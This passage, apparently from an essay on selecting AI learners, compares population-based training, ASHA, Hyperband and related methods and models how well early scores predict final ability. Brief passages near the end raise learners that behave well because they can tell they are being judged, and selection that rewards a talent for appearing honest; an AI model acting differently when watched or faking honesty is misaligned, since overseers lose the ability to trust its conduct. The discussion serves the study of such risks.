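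A larger doubt is whether the comparison treats old checkpoints fairly. The scores come from the last fifth of training, so a separate learner that peaked early and then collapsed counts as a failure, even though a sensible developer would have saved it at its peak. Linked learners can recover from a collapse by copying an older checkpoint, including one of their own. Xu and colleagues did not score each separate learner at its best checkpoint, as chosen by validation.

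With poor settings, doing so would probably narrow the gap considerably, because those learners got worse after reaching their best results. It probably wouldn't close the gap completely, because the linked population kept improving after the separate learners had begun to decline. With tuned settings on Enigmata, the best separate learner was not behind. A fairer comparison would let each separate learner return to its own best checkpoint and try again with gentler settings. That would separate the benefit of copying another learner from the benefit of being able to start again, which the current figures combine.

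A developer with more computing can also enlarge the population. On Enigmata, sixteen linked learners reached a best single test score of 80.96%, compared with 79.36% for eight, but used twice as much computing. With only one run of each size, we can't tell whether the extra eight learners were worth the added computing.

### Stopping the weak without copying the strong

Population-based training compares less favorably with other methods that use the same amount of computing. A developer can stop weak learners early and replace them with new ones, without copying any. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) describes ASHA, a widely tested method of this kind. It builds on successive halving, which trains many learners briefly, keeps the best fraction, gives them several times more training and repeats.

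In one set-up, 256 learners each train for 1/256 of a full run. The best 64 then train for 1/64 of a run, the best 16 for 1/16, the best four for a quarter, and the best one for a full run. Each round uses as much compute as one full run, so the developer can compare 256 candidates with the compute of five full runs, or less if the survivors resume from checkpoints. ASHA does the same thing without making the learners wait for one another. Neither method copies one learner from another, so each survivor is an independent lineage.

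Li and colleagues compared ASHA with a population of 25 learners that followed the 2017 rule, in which the bottom fifth copy the top fifth. ASHA was clearly better on one image-recognition task, where its result in each of five trials beat the population's average. The two were about equal on a second image task. On a language-modelling task with sixteen chips, population-based training was ahead at first, but ASHA finished with the better model in every trial.

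ASHA had two advantages in these comparisons. The possible settings covered a huge range, up to a millionfold for the learning rate in the second image task, so trying many candidates was bound to help, and a population of 25 has only 25 starting points. ASHA can also compare learners with different network sizes, whereas copied weights fit only a network of the same shape, so in the second image task the population could not alter the settings that determine a network's shape. These advantages would shrink if a developer were choosing among upbringings it already considered reasonable. Successive halving relies even more heavily on early scores than copying does, since in this set-up it drops three quarters of the learners after 0.4% of their training.

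In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) compared tuning methods, none of which was their own. Their results deserve some weight because inventors usually report that their own method wins. They tested PB2 and BGT against random search and DEHB. PB2 and BGT are later relatives of population-based training that use a statistical model to choose new settings instead of altering them at random. DEHB combines early stopping with evolutionary search over settings.

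PB2 was erratic when it had only enough computing for ten full training runs. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, it averaged a penalty of 305 (lower is better) when it could adjust all the settings, against 83 for random search and 71 for DEHB. On Pendulum, a similar balancing task, it came first with 78, against 144 for random search and 112 for DEHB. PB2 had eight learners and replaced one at a time, so it had about as many places as the developer in the example. In most runs it changed its settings at most once, so it made little use of its ability to find a schedule.

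Eimer and colleagues then trained new learners with the winning settings, using ten new seeds. On Pendulum, the average penalty for PB2's settings rose from 78 to 841, while the settings found by random search had a penalty of 168 on new seeds. Every method's settings did worse on new seeds to some degree, because the best learner's original score was partly due to luck.

How much this matters depends on whether the developer wants a reusable training recipe or just the finished learner. A recipe has to work on new seeds, so a schedule copied from a lucky learner may be useless. If the developer only wants the finished learner, its training doesn't need to be repeated, and it matters less that luck helped. Copying may well be better at producing a good individual than at discovering how to train one. But the developer should still test that individual again on fresh tasks, since the score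 that got it selected probably overstates its ability.

With a larger budget of 64 full runs, BGT's settings did worse than random search's on two of three simulated robots and better on the third. DEHB beat both on all three. Eimer and colleagues think BGT would do much better with more computing than they allowed. Overall, they found DEHB the most reliable method and concluded that the population-based methods could not match it. They thought random search was a reasonable choice on small budgets, but it gained less from larger ones.

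### How often to copy

The results may be mixed partly because population-based training adds a setting of its own, the amount of training between comparisons. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, point out that this interval varies from paper to paper, usually without explanation, and can change the outcome substantially. They had found earlier that no existing version of the method consistently beats the others. If the interval is too short, a learner that improves slowly at first may be replaced before its later gains appear. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) detects this by comparison with random search, in which learners never copy each other or change their settings. If random search finishes ahead, copying too often has probably damaged long-term performance. The paper's remedy is to run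 several smaller populations side by side, each with a different interval. Chebykin and colleagues note that eight learners are too few to divide in this way.

Their own version is for a developer with enough computing power for eight full training runs. It compares learners frequently at first. When progress stalls, it starts a new round with a longer interval between comparisons. At that point, every learner outside the top group copies the weights of one inside it. The program then shrinks the weights of half the population and adds noise, which keeps some of what those learners know but lets them develop in a new direction. The other half gets entirely new random weights, in case the old ones have reached a state that no amount of noise can get them out of.

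In this version, some learners inherit from the winners and others start over from scratch. On eight tasks, four in image recognition and four with simulated robots, it on average matched or beat five earlier forms of population-based training, random search and ASHA.

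## Why can repeated copying do better than one final choice, and when does it do worse?

A developer who copies learners partway through can keep the best result of each stage and build the next stage on it, while one who chooses only once, among adults, has to take each upbringing whole, with its good and bad stages. We can illustrate the difference in numbers with a simple model of our own, which does not describe any real group of learners.

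### The gain from choosing at every stage

Suppose the adult trait, such as a final exam score, is the sum of a learner's gains over k stages of equal length, and that these gains are random and independent. Let σ be the standard deviation, or spread, of the adult scores of separately raised learners. The variances of independent gains add up, so the gain in each stage has a variance of σ²/k and a standard deviation of σ/√k. Both designs train N learners throughout, so they use the same amount of computing.

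The gain from a choice depends on how far the best of N learners scores above the average. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of N is on average e_N standard deviations above the mean. The value of e_N, called the expected maximum, is 0.56 for two learners, 1.42 for eight, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.07 for thirty-two. It rises slowly because an extra learner raises the maximum only if it beats the best of the others, which becomes less likely as N grows.

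With separate upbringings, the developer chooses once and gains e_N·σ over the average adult. With copying, the developer puts forks of the best learner in all N places after every stage but the last, and then picks the best adult. Each of the k choices gains e_N·σ/√k, so the total is

k × e_N·σ/√k = √k·e_N·σ.

With eight learners and four stages, copying gains 2.85σ and a single final choice gains 1.42σ. If adults average 100 points and σ is 10, the copied winner scores about 128 and the best of the separately raised learners scores about 114. The developer would have to raise roughly 270 learners to do as well without copying.

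*The power of selection* (2022) derives the same formula for genetics. Choosing the best chromosome of each of the 23 kinds gains √23, or about 4.8, times as much as choosing the best whole set. The essay also extends the formula to parts of unequal size, which covers the case of copying only once. If the developer copies after a fraction f of the upbringing and chooses again among the adults, the gain is (√f + √(1 − f))·e_N·σ. With eight learners, this is 2.01σ if the copying happens halfway through the upbringing, and still 1.80σ if it happens after only a tenth.

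In an upbringing of fixed length, the gain from repeated copying grows with the square root of the number of stages, so a developer has to compare learners four times as often to double it. This is because adding stages makes each one shorter, with less variation in it. In *Multi-Stage Bean Machine Visualization*, an interactive demonstration of repeated selection, the gain grows in direct proportion to the number of stages because every round adds the same amount of new variation, however many rounds there are.

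The model copies the best learner into every place, while the developer in the eight-place example replaces only the two weakest learners with forks of the two strongest. With eight learners, the developer's rule raises the group's average by 0.57 of a stage's standard deviation, and the model's rule raises it by 1.42. With perfect scores, the gain from the developer's rule therefore falls between those of the two designs. The model also assumes that forks of one parent drift apart in the next stage as much as unrelated learners would. If they stay closer together, copying gains less, but with four stages it still does better than one final choice as long as their spread is more than a third of that of unrelated learners.

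### When the early score is a poor guide

So far the developer has known exactly how much each stage will add to the adult. Suppose instead that the early signal has a correlation of r with that contribution, where 1 is a perfect guide and 0 is no guide. Choosing by this signal captures a fraction r of the gain, so copying yields r·√k·e_N·σ. This beats an accurate final choice only if r is greater than 1/√k, which is 0.5 for four stages.

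That threshold is a little high, because it assumes that the developer picks the last winner by the same weak signal. If both designs end with an accurate test of adults, only the three earlier comparisons rely on that signal, and copying breaks even when r is 1/(√k + 1), or one third. But if the signal is useless, with r at zero, the copied group gains only 0.71σ, half as much as the separate one, because its eight adults differ only in what happened to them in the last stage.

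Measurement error lowers r, the correlation between test scores and true scores. Suppose every test, early or late, has a random error as large as σ. The final choice compares adults whose true scores also spread by σ, so r is 0.71 and the gain falls from 1.42σ to 1.01σ. Copying compares learners whose true scores spread by only σ/2, because they share a parent and have been apart for one stage. This makes r 0.45, and the gain falls from 2.85σ to 1.27σ. Copying still gains more, but its lead shrinks from 1.43σ to 0.26σ, or from about 100% to about 26% of the final choice's gain.

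A developer who raises the learners separately could match the number of tests used in copying by testing each adult four times and averaging the results. The table gives the gain over the average adult, in units of σ, if the errors of repeated tests are independent.

| Error of one test | Copying, 32 tests | One final choice, 8 tests | One final choice, 32 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
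| 0.5σ | 2.01 | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| σ | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| 2σ | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.01 |

With equal numbers of tests, the two designs do equally well when the error of one test equals σ, whatever the number of stages. Copying does better if the error is smaller, but if it is larger, the developer does better to save all the tests for the adults. Comparing learners more often can't make up for a noisy test. With an error of σ and one test per learner at each comparison, copying among eight learners can never gain more than 1.42σ, however finely the developer divides the upbringing.

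Repeated copying does worse when learners with high early scores tend to grow slowly later. Suppose a learner is five points ahead after stage one because it settled early on a narrow trick, but tends to gain eight points less than the others afterwards. Its forks inherit the trick and end up three points behind on average. Since r reflects the whole lasting effect, a mild trade-off only lowers it, while one that outweighs the early lead makes it negative. If r is −0.2 in every comparison, the copied winner ends up 0.57σ below the average adult, and the developer would have done better to pick at random. An accurate final test would raise the result to 0.28σ above average, still far short of the 1.42σ from separate upbringings. Copying the kindest of Cannell's young agents might well mean a negative r.

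### The winner's curse

The highest score in a group usually belongs to a learner that is both good and lucky, so the developer who picks it should expect it to be worse than its score suggests. This effect is known as the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that it happens even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average before anyone chooses. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error of one standard deviation, yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero through luck alone.

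The disappointment grows with the number of options, to about two standard deviations for thirty equal ones. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best one then tends to be chosen for its actual value. In their 2007 *Correction to* the paper, Smith and Winkler reported an error in their original simulation. The disappointment is larger than they first printed and falls more slowly as the true values move apart.

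*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the standard remedy, which is to shrink each estimate towards what the developer expected before the test, and further if the test is noisy. In the stage model with an error of σ, half of an adult's apparent lead is real, so the top scorer of eight separate adults appears to be 2.01σ above average but is really 1.01σ above. Among forks that have been apart for one stage, only a fifth of the lead is real. The final winner of the copying design appears to be 2.55σ above the average adult but is really 1.27σ above, so its score overstates its lead by more.

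Shrinking the learners' scores toward the average changes how well the developer should expect them to do, but it doesn't change which one ranks first if they have all taken the same test. It can, however, change the choice between a checkpoint with one excellent result and another with four good ones.

Random errors disappear when the winner takes a fresh test, but a lasting habit that raises the score without improving the trait remains, and forks inherit it. Suppose each stage adds as much variation in such habits as in real ability. With eight learners and four stages, copying then gains 2.01σ of real ability and the same amount of false merit, while a single final choice gains 1.01σ of each. Roughly doubling both may be worthwhile for an ability, but it is less so for honesty, where the false merit might be a talent for appearing honest.

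### Go with the winners

Copying helps much more when most learners get stuck for good. David Aldous and Umesh Vazirani studied this case in their 1994 paper "Go with the winners". They imagined a searcher that starts at the root of a tree and takes a random branch at each level. Some branches end early, and the task is to find one of the deepest points. The simple method sends many independent searchers and takes the deepest point any of them reaches. In the cloning method, all the searchers move down one level at a time, and any that hit a dead end move to the positions of searchers that haven't.

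Suppose a path has 20 levels, and half the choices at every level are dead ends. An independent searcher reaches the bottom about once in a million attempts, so it takes about four million searchers for a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. Ten searchers have the same chance if, at each level, those that hit dead ends are replaced with copies of those that didn't. They fail only if all ten hit a dead end at the same level, which has a probability of one in 1,024 at each level.

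Aldous and Vazirani proved that, for a large class of trees, the cloning method needs a number of searchers that grows polynomially with the tree's depth, meaning as a fixed power of the depth. Independent searchers can need a number that grows exponentially, multiplying with every few levels added.

The proof has a condition. Saha, in *Go With the Winners* (2010), gives the number of searchers it requires as a polynomial in the depth multiplied by a quantity κ, which measures how unbalanced the tree is. To calculate κ, take the searchers that would reach some level on their own, and work out each one's chance of going on to a given deeper level. Divide the average of the squares of these chances by the square of their average, and use the pair of levels that gives the largest result. In symbols,

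κ = max over i < j of a(i)/a(j)² × Σ p(v)·a(j|v)².

Here a(i) is the chance that an independent searcher reaches level i, p(v) is its chance of reaching a particular point v on that level, and a(j|v) is its chance of getting from v to level j. If all survivors are equally likely to go further, κ is 1. If only one survivor in a hundred has any chance of doing so, κ is 100, and the guarantee requires a hundred times as many searchers. So for the guarantee to hold with few searchers, reaching a level must be a fair sign of being able to go further.

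A small κ is enough for success, but it isn't necessary. Saha describes trees where κ is enormous and cloning still works with only as many searchers as there are levels. A weaker condition than small κ isn't always enough. In some trees, at least half of the independent searchers that reach each level would be at a point from which some path leads to the bottom, yet a polynomial number of cloning searchers almost always fails to reach the bottom.

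In his most troubling example, adding searchers makes cloning worse. The tree has a broad branch that few searchers enter, which has no dead ends until it stops just short of the bottom. It also has a narrow path that has many dead ends but reaches the bottom. A small group often misses the broad branch by luck and works its way down the narrow path. In a very large group, some searchers are sure to enter the broad branch. They never get stuck on the way down, so copies of them keep replacing the searchers that fail elsewhere. Eventually the whole population is in the broad branch and stops one level too soon. Saha points out in *Do more random bits always help in computation?* that more independent trials can only raise the chance of success, but that this isn't guaranteed when the trials influence one another.

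An upbringing can be structured the same way. A learner that never stumbles as a child may be on the broad branch, and a developer who replaced all the other learners with copies of it would not discover this until the end.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) uses a version of the cloning method to explore video games in which rewards are very rare, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Searchers act at random from saved states of the game. When one fails, it restarts from the state of the survivor with the most reward or, if several are tied, from the least familiar of their states. This found high-scoring routes with about a tenth of the play that standard exploration methods needed. The searchers don't learn. A learner trains on the routes afterwards, so the result shows the value of copying game positions, not of copying learners. A searcher can also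 be alive but no longer able to avoid failure, so if the whole group dies, the method goes back as many as 20 saved generations and tries another way.

### Scores that come in degrees

Most early scores are more informative than a record of who is still alive. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies copying with graded scores in language models that solve mathematics problems. The method copies partly written answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. After each step, a second model estimates how likely each partial answer is to end up correct. An answer whose estimate has just doubled gets, on average, twice as many copies as one whose estimate has not changed.

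Golowich and colleagues prove that this works under two conditions. No single step may multiply an answer's true prospects by more than some factor C, and the estimates must be close to the true prospects on average, with an error D (a chi-squared divergence, which is zero for perfect estimates). With N answers and H steps, the results then differ from the ideal ones by at most

√(H²·C·(D + 1)/N).

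The ideal here is a random choice among finished answers, weighted by their quality. The difference from this ideal is a gap in probability, so it cannot exceed one. For eight learners and four stages, the formula's upper limit on the difference is at least 1.4, even with perfect scores and a C of 1. Eight learners may still do well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The paper also proves that any method that looks only one step ahead needs more copies as the number of steps grows, even if its estimates are always within a constant factor of the truth.

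In the experiments, copying with 32 partial answers beat choosing the best of 32 complete ones on most problems in Math500, a standard math benchmark. The quality of the estimates did not explain this success, because answers were often more accurate where the estimates were further from the true prospects. The theory predicted how closely copying would match the ideal distribution in a simpler task, but that is different from predicting whether answers are correct. Golowich and colleagues leave the gap between the two as an open question.

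### Fast weights and slow settings

Population-based training has its own theory, which concerns settings more than learners. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) treat the training as two processes at different speeds. Ordinary training changes the weights quickly, often over thousands of steps, while copying slowly changes the mix of settings in the population.

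As the population becomes infinitely large and the interval between rounds of copying shrinks towards zero, an equation describes exactly, with no element of chance, what share of the population has any given combination of weights and settings. The proof assumes that the noise in training is equally strong in all directions, and that neither the training objective nor the score changes too steeply.

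In the next case, training is so fast that the weights settle completely between rounds of copying. Settled weights still fluctuate, but their distribution depends only on the current settings. Each combination of settings therefore has an "effective fitness", a kind of average score over all the weights that training with those settings might produce. Copying then selects settings by this average, so the luck of any one learner no longer matters.

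The population's average settings move towards the best ones at an exponential rate if there is a single best combination, it lies within the range of the starting population, and copying favours high scores strongly enough. If the average starts at a distance of 1 from the best settings, it comes within 0.1 after about five rounds of copying per learner.

The theorem guarantees that copying can discover a good recipe, which fits the experiments in which copying improved populations with poor settings. But it assumes that the weights' starting point eventually stops mattering. In the stage model, copying helps only because a fork inherits progress and keeps it. If the weights settled afresh after every copy, a fork would inherit nothing useful except its parent's settings, and early training would have no lasting effect on the finished learner. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a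 developer should copy a learner to preserve what it has developed during training.

Its account of effective fitness does suggest ranking learners by an average of several recent scores. Borghi and colleagues tried this with 500 small networks that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Longer averages gave steadier rankings, and the population improved faster. They leave two cases to future work, finite populations and training that has not settled, and both apply to eight learners partway through a long upbringing.

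## Do early scores predict later ability?

Averaging several scores makes a ranking steadier, but it doesn't help if the leading learner will later be overtaken. Population-based training has this problem with the learning rate. Lowering the rate usually raises a learner's score immediately but limits its later improvement, so a program that copies the current leader tends to lower the rate too soon.

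### Why a low learning rate looks good

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains the effect with a simple model. A learner's error is much more sensitive to some weights than to others. Because each training step uses only a sample of the data, the sensitive weights keep jumping around their best values. Lowering the learning rate reduces this jumping within a few steps, and the error falls. But the other weights may still be far from their best values, and they hardly move at the lower rate.

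We can quantify this with two weights, x and y, and an error of ½(y² + 0.01x²). The sensitive weight y starts at its best value, zero, but each step pulls it towards a random target with a standard deviation of 1. The insensitive weight x starts at 10 and moves towards zero without noise. One learner trains at a learning rate of 0.1 throughout, while the other trains at 1 for 100 steps and then at 0.1.

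| Average error after | Rate always 0.1 | Rate 1, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 100 steps | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 120 steps | 0.42 | 0.10 |

The low-rate learner is ahead at every comparison during the first 100 steps, so a developer who copied the leader at any of those points would copy the wrong one. Twenty steps after the other learner's rate drops, the low-rate learner's error is four times the other learner's.

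Wu and colleagues prove that choosing the best learning rate for the next step does no harm in their model if there is no noise, or if the error is equally sensitive to every weight. Most neural networks meet neither condition. When they tuned the learning rate of real networks for the best result 100 steps ahead, they got rates that were too low by several orders of magnitude.

### Scoring learners by how fast they improve

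Two of the inventors of population-based training, Dalibard and Jaderberg, later tried to correct this fault in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). They trained networks to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The usual hand-made schedule for this task raises the learning rate over the first five passes through the data, holds it steady, and then cuts it tenfold at passes 30, 60 and 80. Ordinary population-based training began cutting the rate almost immediately.

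The FIRE PBT method divides the learners into sub-populations arranged in a chain. In the last sub-population, the program works in the ordinary way and copies whichever learner has the best current score. In each earlier one, it ranks learners by how good a starting point their weights would be for the next sub-population. To measure this, the program copies a learner's weights, gives the copy the settings of the best learner in the next sub-population, and trains it. The faster the copy improves, the higher the original learner ranks. A learner with a high learning rate can therefore rank well despite a poor current score.

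If the test copy is clearly improving faster than the learner whose settings it borrowed, that learner replaces its own weights with the test copy's. Weights move this way from sub-populations with high learning rates to those with progressively lower ones, so the finished network has been trained on a full schedule of decreasing learning rates.

Comparing raw speeds would favour weak learners, because early progress is easy. The program therefore compares two test copies only from the point where they reach the same score. Suppose one copy starts at step 1,000 and the other starts at step 1,500 with a higher score. The first copy reaches that score at step 1,150. At step 2,000, the program compares the first copy's progress from step 1,150 to 1,650 with the second's from step 1,500 to 2,000. In the two-weight example, a test copy of the high-rate learner at step 100 would fall from 0.57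 to 0.10 in twenty steps, while one of the low-rate learner would fall only from 0.44 to 0.42.

Dalibard and Jaderberg then trained new networks from scratch with the schedules each method had found. Accuracy was 71.7% with population-based training's schedules, 76.5% with FIRE PBT's, and 76.6% with the hand-made one. FIRE PBT also learned faster and reached higher final scores than population-based training and random search on two simulated robots. On ImageNet, though, it only roughly matched the schedule engineers already had, and an experiment with 50 learners used about 50 times the computing of a single run.

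FIRE PBT assumes that if two learners have similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish better, and that a learner's gains shrink steadily while its settings stay fixed. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* calls the first assumption quite strong. It leaves FIRE PBT out of its experiments because there is no public code and the original paper omits important details. It argues for waiting longer before comparing learners, because the best way to judge long-term performance is to measure it directly.

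Its results show how much a ranking can change. In each group, 32 learners practised controlling a simulated robot, and the table gives the best learner's reward, summarised over seven repeats.

| Robot | Separate, 50 million steps | Copying, 50 million steps | Separate, 1 billion steps | Copying, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
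| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

On Walker2D, populations that compared learners every million steps and copied the promising ones were ahead of separate training at 50 million steps. They gained almost nothing over the next 950 million, while the best separate learner more than doubled its reward. Most populations that waited 10, 25 or 50 million steps between comparisons finished ahead of separate training. The best interval was 50 million steps for the Humanoid robot and 25 million for HalfCheetah.

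### Stopping learners at several ages

Successive halving also uses early scores to decide which learners to stop. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) applied this existing algorithm to the choice of training settings. It was typically about ten times faster than their baselines at reaching comparable accuracy. But the developer has to decide in advance whether to start many learners and judge them early, or start a few and judge them later.

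Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, describe what the right choice depends on. Suppose two learners will finish four points apart. Their early ranking is certain to be right only once each is within two points of its own final score. If scores settle slowly, or if the finalists are close together, the developer has to wait longer. Since nobody knows these things beforehand, Hyperband runs several versions of successive halving. Here is its plan for learners whose full training is 81 passes through the data, with the number of learners that reach each age:

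| Schedule | 1 pass | 3 passes | 9 passes | 27 passes | 81 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| B | – | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| C | – | – | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| D | – | – | – | 6 | 2 |
| E | – | – | – | – | 5 |

Schedule A stops 54 of its 81 learners after little more than 1% of their full training. It uses 405 passes, the equivalent of five full upbringings, or 297 if the survivors resume from checkpoints. Schedule E raises five learners separately and chooses among them once they are fully trained. Hyperband spends part of its budget on each schedule, so it can't do very badly whether or not early scores predict later ability.

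With a small network that reads handwritten digits, schedule B gave the best results on average over 70 trials, and Hyperband came close. On two of three harder image tasks, a schedule as aggressive as A beat every other method by a wide margin. As in the tests of ASHA, though, the learners had randomly chosen settings, and some settings are so bad that one early score is enough to rule them out.

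ASHA adds some errors. It promotes a learner as soon as that learner is in, say, the top third of those tested so far, and later arrivals may push it out. Li and colleagues estimate in their paper on ASHA that this causes roughly √n mistaken promotions among n learners, or about nine among 81. These promotions are mistaken only by the ranking at that age. None of these methods finishes training the learners it stops, so a developer who uses them never finds out how many of those learners would have ended up among the best.

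### Runs that differ only by chance

Testing whether early scores predict later ability requires letting every learner finish training. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, did this with 2,100 copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights. They trained each copy further on one of four tasks, making three passes through the data. Copies trained on the same task differed only in the order of the data and the starting values of a new final layer of 2,048 weights. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between runs, in hundredths of the task's score.

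| Task | Runs | Test items | Spread | Early ranking close to the final one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 625 | 409 | 6.1 | During the first pass |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 625 | 277 | 6.9 | During the first pass |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 625 | 1,043 | 10.1 | During the first pass |
| SST: is a film review positive? | 225 | 873 | 0.28 | After the second pass |

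Dodge and colleagues call the rank correlations at these points high, but they show them as coloured maps and give no numbers in the text. They also rank each run by its best score so far, so a run that peaks early and then gets worse is still ranked by its peak. This makes early and late results agree more.

Much of the agreement on the first three tasks probably comes from failed runs. Many copies learned nothing useful and scored about the same as always giving the most common answer, and this was often obvious within half a pass. On SST, where the final scores were very close together, the early ranking was much less informative. The spread in those scores was also smaller than the test's error. With 873 reviews and an accuracy near 95%, the choice of reviews alone can shift a score by about 0.7 points. All the copies were tested on the same reviews, so part of that error cancels out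 when they are compared, but the top copy might well not come first on new reviews.

Some luck came from the starting weights, before any training. One set of starting weights for the final layer ranked first on two of the four tasks, second on another and third on the last.

Dodge and colleagues recommend starting many runs, stopping most of them early and finishing the rest. On the MRPC task, with enough computing for 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41 runs, train them all for 30% of the full length, and finish only the 11 most promising. This uses 41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20 full runs of computing, the same formula as for copying with 41 young learners and 11 adults. On three of the four tasks, the best time to stop the weaker runs was after 20 to 30% of training.

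The gain over finishing all 20 was small but fairly consistent. It may be slightly overstated, because Dodge and colleagues chose the best plan after simulating many plans on the same runs. The chosen plan waits until nearly a third of the way through training, then keeps about a quarter of the learners, which is far more cautious than Hyperband's schedule A. All the copies also came from one trained model, so the result is better evidence about ranking forks than about ranking learners raised separately from the start.

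### Curves that cross or fall

An early leader can lose its place only if its learning curve crosses another learner's. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how regular learning curves are for 24 standard learning methods, mostly older and simpler than today's large networks. On 72 carefully chosen datasets, about 14% of the curves had a statistically significant irregularity, meaning that the error rose at some point or its improvement sped up where it should have slowed down. In 7% of the curves, the error rose and had not come back down by the end. Up to 5% of curves could have been flagged as irregular by chance, so the true share may be lower.

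Decision trees had irregular curves 1.5% of the time and small neural networks 28%, though standardising the input data removed most of the networks' irregularities. Yan and colleagues then ran successive halving on two groups of five methods. It nearly always picked the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed. In the group whose curves often crossed, it did so less often, and the chosen method's final error was further from the best available.

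These curves show how performance changes with the amount of training data, but each amount is tested on a newly trained learner rather than on one learner as it grows up. The learners being compared also use different methods. The curves are therefore only indirect evidence about eight learners of the same design. A more direct example comes from the experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which the language models that started with poor settings improved at first and then collapsed.

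A developer can try to predict whether two learners' curves will cross by fitting a formula to the early part of each. Yan and colleagues note that such formulas often do no better than picking whichever learner has the best latest score. The formulas also fit irregular curves, where a developer most needs them, much worse than regular ones.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities appear with almost no warning. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. After the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, it should predict another 9.

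Models trained from different seeds acquired this ability at very different points in training. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded by the end, while some smaller models never did. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

The jump came when attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier words the model uses, learned the right pattern. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from the checkpoint after a jump into the one before it, and this restored most of the missing performance. The experiment shows what caused the jump but can't be used to predict one, because it needs the later checkpoint.

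Suppose one of eight learners has such an ability at the end of stage one. If the learners are large enough that all eight will eventually acquire it, the early one was lucky with its timing, and copying it brings no lasting benefit. If many would never acquire it, copying is valuable, because the copies start with the ability and Baherwani and colleagues found that models kept it. The early score is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Before any of the eight has the ability, ranking them by their scores on this task is close to random.

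Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a general measure of progress can miss such differences completely. They took a language model with half a billion weights, reset its last layers with 80 different random seeds, and trained each version further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required form, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. Yet their training losses, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, formed a single smooth cluster. When the researchers used a model three times as large, it learned the form with every seed.

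In another experiment, 80 small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct English one and a simpler one based on word order. On new sentences that distinguished the rules, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero. Both groups would have scored the same on a test made of sentences like the training examples.

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, making ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found that language-model training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. A single run is therefore usually representative, and an early ranking of seeds by general ability often ranks models that are nearly tied. Researchers could use the saved checkpoints to measure directly how well an early ranking predicts the final one. For large language models trained from different random starts,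 that measurement would be more useful than any of the indirect evidence.

### When to trust an early ranking

An early ranking is most reliable when the learners have the same settings when they are compared. If their learning rates differ, the developer can fork each learner, train the forks briefly at the same low rate, and compare them. In the two-weight example, twenty steps of this training would have reversed the ranking.

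The developer also has to wait for the effects of the last change to settle, and the wait depends on the purpose of the comparison. Dodge and colleagues could spot failures within the first sixth of training but needed two thirds of it to rank runs that all succeeded.

Differences between learners' scores must be larger than the test's error. If one learner solves 75% of problems and another solves 77%, a developer needs to give each about 3,600 problems for the gap to equal two standard errors, assuming the two sets of problems are independent. Giving both learners the same problems usually reduces that number, but a quick exam of 200 problems is still useful only for finding failures.

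There should also be no important ability about to appear. An early test can't show whether one is, but the histories of earlier learners of the same size and design can at least show when such jumps tend to happen.

A developer could check all of this at once by raising a first group separately and correlating early scores with adult ones, but the group would have to be large. In the four-stage model, copying breaks even when the correlation between an early signal and a stage's lasting contribution is one third. Because three more stages of luck follow stage one, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17 between scores after stage one and final scores. With eight learners, a true correlation of zero would often produce a measured correlation anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4 by chance. The developer would need to raise about 140 learners to adulthood to tell 0.17 from zero with reasonable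 confidence.

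## Does good conduct early in an upbringing predict adult character?

Adult ability is easy to test, so a developer who raises a large enough first group of learners can find out how well early scores predict it. Character is harder to measure, even in adults, because a learner that can tell it is being judged may behave well for that reason. An early score is even weaker evidence of adult character, because a young learner may lack the skills or opportunity to reveal its character, and the rest of its upbringing may change that character.

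### The same conduct for different reasons

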